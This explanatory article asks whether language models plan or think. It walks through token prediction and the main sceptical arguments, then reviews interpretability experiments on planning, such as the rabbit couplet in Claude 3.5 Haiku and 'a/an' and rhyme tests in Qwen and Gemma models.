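# Do language models have plans or thoughts of their own?

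## How a language model writes, and the argument that it cannot plan

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. To produce an essay, a proof or a reply in a conversation, a program picks one of these according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, gives the longer text back to the network, and repeats the process. Some people who know this process well conclude that a language model cannot have plans or thoughts of its own, while others point to experiments that seem to show plans inside the network. They disagree partly about how the network works and partly about what "plan" and "thought" mean.

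### From a text to the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, pieces that are generally smaller than a word and larger than a letter. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives "re", "happi", "the" and the question mark as examples, and puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, which is a list of numbers, and the network first replaces each token in the prompt with its vector.

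The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The numbers the layers produce for a particular text are called activations. Part of each layer works on one position at a time, and the other part, attention, carries information between positions. For each position, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every earlier position. The better the match, the larger the share of that earlier position's "value" the network adds in. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention allows the vector at "it" to take up information from "class". In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

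From the top layer's vector at the last position the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, and the program draws one token from it at random. Greedy decoding would take "all" every time instead, and a setting called temperature can make the probabilities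 more or less even before the draw. The program appends the token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole text follows from these steps by the product rule. For a prompt $c$ and a continuation of $N$ tokens,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the program writes "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is not specific to language, and *Head-Aware Key-Value Compression for Efficient Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) uses it for images split into tokens.

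In training, an algorithm runs the network on an enormous amount of human text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. This sum equals the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities, which is the probability of the whole text, so lowering the error makes whole texts more probable. The resulting network completes text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training then continues the process on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and on human judgements about which of two responses is better.

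### What stays fixed and what builds up

Jurafsky and Martin point out that the context and the activations change during a conversation, but nothing the user types alters the weights. Once generation has begun, the prompt has no special status, because the user's words and the model's own earlier words are all tokens in one sequence.

Earlier positions never depend on later ones, so the keys and values the network computes for a token stay valid as the text grows. Programs therefore store them in a KV cache and, at each step, compute keys and values only for the newest token. Krishnamurthy treats this cache as the internal state of the whole process. The current cache and the token just drawn completely determine the next cache.

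The weights and the text so far determine everything in this store. If the program deleted the store and ran the same text through again, it would get the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. But the store can hold a lot of information that the text doesn't show. For example, if the layers work out the result of a sum while processing a question, that result can be in the activations, available to later positions, before any digit of it appears in the text.

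Later positions can use what the thirtieth layer computed only from the thirty-first layer upwards, so a chain of unwritten steps can be no longer than the number of layers. In the ordinary design, only a written token goes back to the bottom layer and passes through all the layers again. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) describe this limit in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* and propose a feedback connection to remove it.

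### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. After the opening "The keys to the cabinet", for example, English requires "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner explain that to test whether a network represents this information, a researcher records the activations at some layer for many sentences with singular and plural subjects, then trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe also succeeds on sentences that were not used in training, the activations carry the information. But the pattern it reads may be a by-product that has no influence on the verb the network produces.

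An intervention changes a model's activations during a run without changing the text. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, and patching copies in activations from another run. Researchers can also erase information from the activations. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number, the network became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which means that it had been relying on that information.

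*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a more vivid example. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers had trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that are easier to interpret, and they found a group of these units that seemed to stand for Texas. When they turned this group down and turned up a California group, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so activating the Texas group must have been one of the steps toward "Austin".

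Lindsey and colleagues treat their diagrams of such pathways as hypotheses because the diagrams describe the imitation, not the original model. They think the most important check is how an intervention affects the original model's output. But a strong enough intervention may force a network into behaviour that it would never show otherwise. The researchers sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer when they swapped in places that were not US states.

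### The sceptical argument in six claims

Few sceptics make the whole argument at once. Assembled from several writers, it consists of these claims:

1. A language model writes one token at a time, so it does not look ahead.
2. It keeps no unspoken commitment from one token to the next.
3. Its words are random draws, so it decides nothing.
4. There is only text, with no thought behind it.
5. It is a fixed function of its input.
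6. It borrows whatever plans appear in its text from the people it imitates.

The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram gave the best-known version of the claim that language models do not look ahead. He said in a talk that ChatGPT "doesn't have a global plan" as it writes each word. The forum post *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* quotes and disputes this, arguing that the course of a ChatGPT story looks very much like a plan, though a loose one that does not fix the individual sentences. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) are more careful in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*. They say that language models have no explicit mechanism for devoting computation to distant text, and they add a separate planner to supply one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports the view that next-token predictors are "ill-suited for planning tasks"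 as an informal intuition, and constructs a counterexample to make it precise.

The product rule shows where the inference is weak. Any probability distribution over whole texts factors into next-token probabilities, including a distribution over texts whose writers all worked backwards from the last line. The exact probability of a next token is a sum over every complete text that could follow from it, so getting the odds of "an" against "a" exactly right requires taking account of the word after the article. *Anticipation in LLMs*, another forum post, similarly argues that people write with some idea of where they are going, so predicting their words well may require anticipation too. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Blondel and colleagues that next-token training is in effect training to plan whole sequences,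 though it adds that models' behaviour when they generate text is more complicated. None of this establishes that a given network plans, since it might get "an" right from surface regularities alone. Finding out requires an experiment on the network's activations.

Jahrens and Martinetz put the claim about unspoken commitments in the form of a game. A user asks a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors silently and to report when it has chosen. The chatbot reports that it has. If it really had, then just before it names its choice the next-token distribution should have collapsed onto one of the three. They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output probabilities and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. The activations are such a function, $State_t = f(X_1,\dots,X_t)$, and so

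$$I(State_t; Y_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_t) = 0$$

Someone who knows the weights and the text so far learns nothing more about the next token $Y_t$ by looking at the activations. Thoughts in their sense are therefore impossible in these models.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the definition, which excludes any inner state determined by the text, however elaborate. A network that always settled on "rock" after this exact conversation would also satisfy the equation. Jahrens and Martinetz anticipate this objection and argue that training makes the network match the whole population of speakers who might be having the conversation, some of whom pick paper, so the distribution stays spread out. This second argument can be tested, because it is about what training produces. It fits pretraining better than post-training, which no longer aims to match a population. A commenter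 in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word* takes the milder view that the model may have a plan but has to build it anew from the text at every token, and that the plan could change completely with the next one. The stored keys and values count against the claim that the model starts anew each time, but whether later positions use an earlier plan is again a question for experiment.

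*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument about chance. The same prompt can produce different answers because the program draws from a learned distribution, but in Keshet's view the draw involves no weighing of alternatives: "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". On this account, free will does not need chance and consists in acting for reasons and being able to regard the action as one's own. Jahrens and Martinetz also hold that a model's choices either come from the sampling or were already fixed by the conversation. They propose feeding the network a random vector at the start and training it to stick to whatever decision the vector produces, whereas for Keshet no amount of randomness would help. Both Keshet and Jahrens and Martinetz have to account for the fact that the network finishes its computation for each token before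 the draw, so greedy decoding removes the draw without changing that computation.

The claim that there is only text has a longer history in philosophy. Bender and Koller argued in 2020, as Millière and Buckner report, that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones. Keshet draws the same conclusion about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since the reasoning is more text from the same source. Opponents reply that words can refer through their history of use in a community, regardless of what goes on in the speaker, or that meaning lies in the relations between concepts,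 many of which are recorded in text. These replies defend the meaning of the words but leave open whether the network has any plans or thoughts behind them.

Few dispute that a model is a fixed function of its input. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan defines a language model, strictly speaking, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one. He also regrets that readers took his earlier paper to mean that chatbots are *just* next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. Keshet does draw a conclusion of that kind, from the premise that learned input-output mappings fully characterise how the models operate. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for one version of the inference, which holds that predicting tokens must be all the network does because pretraining minimises errors in predicting them. This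 overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a complete description of the system. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that a determined reductionist could say these systems only crunch numbers and do not even predict words. Nobody stops at that description, and the reasons for describing number crunching as prediction may also justify a higher-level description. The fallacy is real, but exposing it only removes an argument against thoughts in a language model. Someone who believes in them still has to say which functions have thoughts.

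The claim that a model's plans are borrowed does not depend on the other claims. Keshet distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a state is about something for the subject who has it, from derived intentionality, which outsiders confer. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake on the thermometer's part. Keshet argues that a model's apparent intentions are also derived. Lederman and Mahowald, whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, make a related proposal called bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are a cultural technology and their outputs inherit meaning from the human texts in the training data. If outputs can inherit meaning this way, they might inherit plans too. A model that arranges the clues in a murder mystery to point to the butler could be repeating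 a habit of mystery writers.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Plans or thoughts of their own" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether there is a plan. A plan here is a representation of something later in the text that affects what comes before it. It can be a hidden plan, in the model's activations, or a written plan, in text the model has produced and can read again. Researchers can use probes and interventions to find out whether a given model has a hidden plan on a given task, without first settling the nature of the mind.

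Whether the model has a thought depends much more on the standard for what counts as one. Jahrens and Martinetz require hidden information that the text does not determine. Keshet requires a state that means something to the subject who has it. A less demanding reader would accept any inner state that has a definite content and affects what the model writes, and philosophers' theories of belief and intention differ on whether even that is necessary. An experiment can show that a state exists and what it does, but not which of these standards is right. Conscious experience is a further question, and none of the six claims depends on it.

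A plan or thought found in the network might not be the network's own. The network computes probabilities for the words of any speaker in a text, whether a helpful assistant, a liar in a novel or a sports commentator. If an intervention showed that the network represents the liar's last line before it writes his first, there would be a plan, but it could belong to the network or the character, or be a pattern learned from the novelists in the training data. The measurements would look the same in each case.

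The following cases test the six claims in turn. Rhyming couplets test whether a model looks ahead, and guessing games test whether it can commit to something it hasn't said. Many answers to one prompt show how much the random draws decide. Experiments on concepts that a model never writes down, and on reasoning that it does write down, address the claim that there is only text. An imaginary lookup table takes the idea of a fixed function to its extreme. Names that a model invents, words that someone else puts into its answer, and characters that it plays all raise the question of borrowing.

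## A rhyming couplet written by Claude 3.5 Haiku

To study planning, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Under greedy decoding, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. A poor choice of the six words before it could leave no word that does both.

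### Two ways to reach the rhyme

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two strategies for writing a rhyming line. A model can improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the final position, or it can plan, choosing the rhyming word in advance and then writing the line to end with it. We can't tell from the finished couplet which strategy the model used, because many animals could follow "like a starving" and an improvising model could have found the one that rhymes.

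The two strategies should produce different activations. If the model improvises, features for sound and meaning should combine at the last position, where both favour "rabbit". The activations at the line break might already represent the sound to be matched, since the first line has fixed it, but they need not represent any particular word. Changing them should not affect an earlier word in the second line, such as "like". If the model plans, the activations at the line break should represent a specific word, and changing that word should change both the ending and the words that lead up to it.

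The researchers expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work. They are therefore less likely to have seen a plan because they hoped for one, although they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance.

### Features and attribution graphs

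A single neuron in a language model is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of imitation network used in the Dallas example, and described it in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces the part of each layer that works on one position at a time and leaves attention unchanged.

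The substitute's units are called features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training pushes the substitute to reproduce the outputs of the original neurons while keeping most features at zero. Only around a hundred features are active at a typical token, and many respond to something a person can name. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. For example, one feature in the poetry study is active on the word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

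The substitute does not match the original exactly, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They hold attention fixed at the pattern the original model used on that prompt, and wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back. The corrected version's output then matches the original's exactly. The added differences, called error nodes, have no interpretation, and their size indicates how much of the computation the features do not explain.

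With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, connected to a later feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to it. The total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes error nodes and the vectors of the prompt's tokens as well as features. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, traced back from an output word to whatever promoted it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group by hand the remaining features that have related meanings and play similar roles.

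### "Rabbit" at the line break

The line break is its own token, the last one before the model writes "His". Tracing back from "rabbit" showed that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active there. The path started at the "it" of "grab it". Features on that token activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which activated the features for the two candidate words. The candidate-word features then fed "say rabbit" features at the position just before the final word, which raised the probability of "rabbit". Other groups of features promoted parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "grab" shares with both candidates.

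These findings were about the corrected substitute, so the researchers then intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, or injected features for different ones. These changes strongly affected the probabilities for the last word.

They then tried an intervention at different tokens, one at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosting the "green" feature, which they had found in a separate poem. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break. This counts against the view that a model has to rebuild its plan from the text at every token. The couplet's words were the same in every trial, so if the network had worked out the ending from those words only at the last position, a change at the line break would have made no difference. The last position must have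 used what the network had computed seven words earlier, through the stored keys and values.

However, this test is narrower than the others. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that it rests on a single poem and that the original study reports neither the steering strength nor the baseline probabilities. Without those numbers, it is hard to judge how strongly the researchers had to steer the model, or whether stronger steering would also have worked at other positions.

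### Words on the way to the rhyme

The researchers also made an attribution graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. It showed the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoting a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and so helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives the new ending as "a powerful habit", in place of "like a starving rabbit". The grammar changed along with the noun, because hunger can be called a habit without a comparison.

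In a further experiment, the researchers intervened at the line break and had the model rewrite the whole second line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. The model restructured the line to reach an ending that matched the intervention. Anthropic reports that when the researchers injected "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

The changes in the middle of the line are stronger evidence of planning than the changed ending. The changed ending could also come from a much simpler mechanism, in which the network stores a few rhymes at the line break, writes the middle of the line without using them, and then takes the last word from the list. Altering the list would then alter the ending. This would be a minimal kind of forward planning, since a word represented in advance causes itself to be written, but not backward planning, in which the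 later word also shapes the words before it. A stored list of rhymes doesn't explain "like", which doesn't rhyme with anything in the couplet and has no special connection with rabbits. The model was more likely to write "like" because of the word the line was going to end with.

The timing of the injected word also matters. A crude push toward a word might make a model write it immediately, as happened when Jacopin steered much smaller open models at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead often wrote several other words first and put the injected word at the end of the line.

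A sceptic could still argue that the "rabbit" features set the line's topic rather than its last word, and that "rabbit" becomes likely only after enough related words have been written. This could explain some of the altered lines, but it explains "like" poorly, because "like" belongs to no topic. It also doesn't explain why these words so often come exactly at the end of the line. However, the evidence falls a little short of the definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, which requires the planned word to influence every token leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the influence in detail for one middle word and otherwise compared whole lines.

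### Twenty-five other poems

To test whether the effect went beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead naturally to their last words. Other lines are more strained, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One of the lines shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

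Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme instead of selecting a different one. The 70% figure therefore measures what happens when researchers supply the word to end on, not how often the model chooses one in advance on its own. It is still good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can write toward a word represented at the line break, and that this ability is not limited to a poem the researchers picked because it worked.

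### How much the result supports

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that either their features failed to capture the planned words in the other poems or the model does not always plan. The attribution graphs cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, because a plan hidden in the error nodes would not appear as a planned-word feature.

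The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards cases where the tools worked. One such case is enough to answer the sceptic's first claim, that writing one token at a time makes it impossible to look ahead. It is not enough to show that the model usually plans its sentences, because most prose does not constrain its final word as strictly as a couplet does.

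Another problem is that the replacement model may compute its outputs differently from the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement model, run without corrections, matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts, excluding easy prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. The corrections make the outputs agree, but they do not guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* gives an example from a toy model with known workings. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps, which reproduces the model's behaviour but misdescribes how the model produces it. The training pressure to keep few features active can encourage this.

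This gives some reason to doubt the exact path from "it" through the rhyming sounds to "rabbit". It casts much less doubt on the claim that something at the line break controls the ending, because the researchers tested that claim by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku and observing what it wrote. They had also chosen their labels and groups before they measured the effects. However, the graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they show what information moved from the line break to later positions but not why the model attended to the line break at all. Anthropic concedes in its own summary that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

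Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic keeps the model and its 30 million features private. Jacopin notes that nobody outside the company has checked the steering-location result from end to end. Ameisen and colleagues published guidance on training transcoders and the code for their graph interface so that others could apply the method elsewhere. Findings on open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds little planning when Qwen-3 models complete couplets. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a method without transcoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They again found signs of "rabbit" at the line break, in Claude Opus 4.6, but their attempts to redirect the rhyme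 succeeded only about half the time.

### A plan or a set of options

At the line break, the model had features active for both "rabbit" and "habit". If planning means deciding on a word in advance, two candidates look more like options still under consideration than a plan. Lindsey and colleagues, however, describe the features as alternative plans that the model holds in parallel. They see a signature of planning in the model's considering several alternatives and in the fact that nudging it towards one changes what it writes.

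Training also favors keeping both endings available, because some writers would finish this couplet with "rabbit" and others with "habit". So the presence of two active candidates doesn't show that the model has settled on one.

Each candidate word could also shape the line that ended in it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So "rabbit" was a hidden plan in the unaltered run, and "habit" was an alternative that the model could carry out but did not. The experiments do not identify a point at which the model dropped one candidate and committed to the other. There may be no such point, and each new word may simply have made one ending more likely until the other was no longer possible.

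The plan here is also small, just one word. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a model could have a ready-made feature for every plan more complex than that. They presume it can represent such plans by combining features, but they leave open how.

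## The couplet test in open models

The rabbit couplet comes from one private model. Other researchers have since run similar tests on open models, whose weights anyone can download, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One group reports planning in all 23 models it tried, while another finds a working plan at the line break in only one of 14. The measurements conflict much less than these conclusions suggest, because the groups define a plan differently and test for it in different ways.

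### Why a readable future word is not yet a plan

Much of the earlier work used probes. If a probe can predict from the activations at one position what the model will write several positions later, that can suggest the model has planned it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* reasons this way about Llama and Qwen models that generated random sequences. Their activations explained part of the variation in the coming tokens at almost every layer, though much less of it at greater distances. As the context grew, the fit rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much the computation before a token reveals about later ones. This computation was informative mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but it stayed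 informative further ahead in path-finding problems.

Hanna and Ameisen object to this inference in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. While it is writing "4", a probe could easily predict "12", because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two each time, so it doesn't need to think about 12 to write 4.

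They also tested the inference on real models. They gave each model the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama-3 8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually stayed the same. The sentences also showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals. A plan spread over several positions might have survived this intervention, but the researchers had clearly not located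 one with their successful probe.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions, both about causes. Suppose the text so far has $n$ tokens. A model plans a word $t$ if its activations contain a representation of $t$ that meets both:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so that at least one other token comes first.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write words in between that make $t$ fit.

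Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", without knowing the name of any capital, so the representation did not shape the text leading up to "Austin".

Nainani and colleagues had proposed similar criteria in 2025, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Their criterion of future-token encoding requires a feature that ranks the future word near the top when translated into scores for the vocabulary. Precursor influence requires that subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the future word, and removes the future word from the output. This formal test is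 weaker than their informal description, which requires influence on every token along the way. It also requires less than backward planning in one respect, because the words in between have to change but don't have to suit the planned word. An intervention that only disrupted the sentence could therefore pass. The researchers guard against this by answering "can't say" when the altered text is nonsense. They give the same answer when the future word already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to it there.

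They applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a model about 2 billion parameters (weights) in size. Given the line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for the sounds of "grab it" and features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab", combined only at the final position to produce "habit". Gemma-2-2B apparently improvised the same rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had considered in advance.

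The same small model did plan when writing some computer programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In the correct program, the list's name is followed by a comma and an instruction that ends in "x[1]", which means the second element because Python counts from zero. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model was choosing the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model had therefore chosen the comma because of the "1" that would come later. Among 60 programs that the model wrote correctly, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached no clear conclusion about the rest.

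### Work done for later and work that happens to help later

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) drew an older distinction, separate from these definitions, between two explanations for why activations at one position help a model at later positions. Under pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later as well.

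Ordinary training can produce either. Let $\ell_j$ be the error in predicting the token at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$. The training signal is then

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms in which $j$ equals $i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. The terms in which $j$ is greater than $i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to help with later predictions. Training therefore pushes the network to prepare for tokens further on, even though each error concerns a single next token. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the terms in which $j$ is greater than $i$ and compared them with ordinary models. A large difference in performance would be evidence of pre-caching.

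The researchers first built a task that required a network to compute results before it needed them. At each position the network received a random number, and it sometimes had to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and output the sum. A two-layer network can do this well if it works out each sine when the number arrives. In one version of the task, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. A network that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26. With real language the difference was much smaller. The small model GPT-2 did almost as well with myopic training, but in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model the gap was no longer negligible.

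Pre-caching is different from planning. A stored sine is used to compute a later answer, but it doesn't represent any planned output. A representation of "accountant" that makes a model write "an" is useful immediately, so it could arise even without any pressure to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues investigated why training produced a computation, while the later studies examine how it affects the text.

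### "An accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is the simplest test of whether a model prepares for a later word or relies on surface regularities. Hanna and Ameisen ran it on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one completed example and an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it should be "accountant". The correct next word was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105.

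All five models did well on "a", which is also the more common article in English, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Performance on "an" rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest model did moderately well at naming the profession or object, so not knowing the noun doesn't explain the smaller models' errors. The problem was clearer in a second test, where small models followed a prompt about five dogs, four of which had left, with sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect their choice of verb.

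The researchers then examined the models' internals using transcoders, each of which imitates one layer. At the word "is", before the article, the largest model had active features for "accountant", which fed into features that promote "an". When the researchers set the features for the coming noun to zero, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, performance on "an" improved greatly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Cases that called for "a" hardly changed, perhaps because the models write "a" by default.

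Noun features such as "accountant" influence the choice of "an" mostly through other features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by altering the noun features again while holding the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. This is evidence against simple word association, in which the "accountant" feature would add directly to the score for "an" with no planning mechanism in between. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also used features for the upcoming number to choose the verb.

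Both conditions hold here, and surface regularities don't explain the largest model's results. But the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects, so this is backward planning over the shortest possible distance. The planning is also inconsistent. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese nouns need particular measure words, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping in features for another noun changed the measure word in between about 20% and 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models, though the researchers used only ten sentences.

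### Forward but not backward in Qwen's couplets

A couplet gives a model more room to prepare. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line under greedy decoding. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

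The attribution graphs suggest that the model began this reply with little planning. About halfway through the line, features that usually signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They led the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active, and to bring that sound forward. The sound features then stayed active until they contributed to "laid". When the researchers boosted the line-ending features near the start of the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early. Some rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

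To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderate success, given that the models often fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

The words in the middle of the line also changed, but random sampling alone would cause some change. So the researchers compared steering with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unadjusted. They counted how many tokens each new line shared with the original greedy line before the two diverged. Steered lines diverged no sooner than sampled ones in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but sooner in those with 8 and 14 billion, even when the steered model used greedy decoding. In the larger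 models, the rhyme information therefore affected the middle of the line more than sampling alone did.

Different wording alone does not show backward planning, because the new words might not lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word off both the original line and the steered line. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. If the steered line's wording led up to that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both. Larger models tended to reach it slightly more often from the steered line, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning in couplets.

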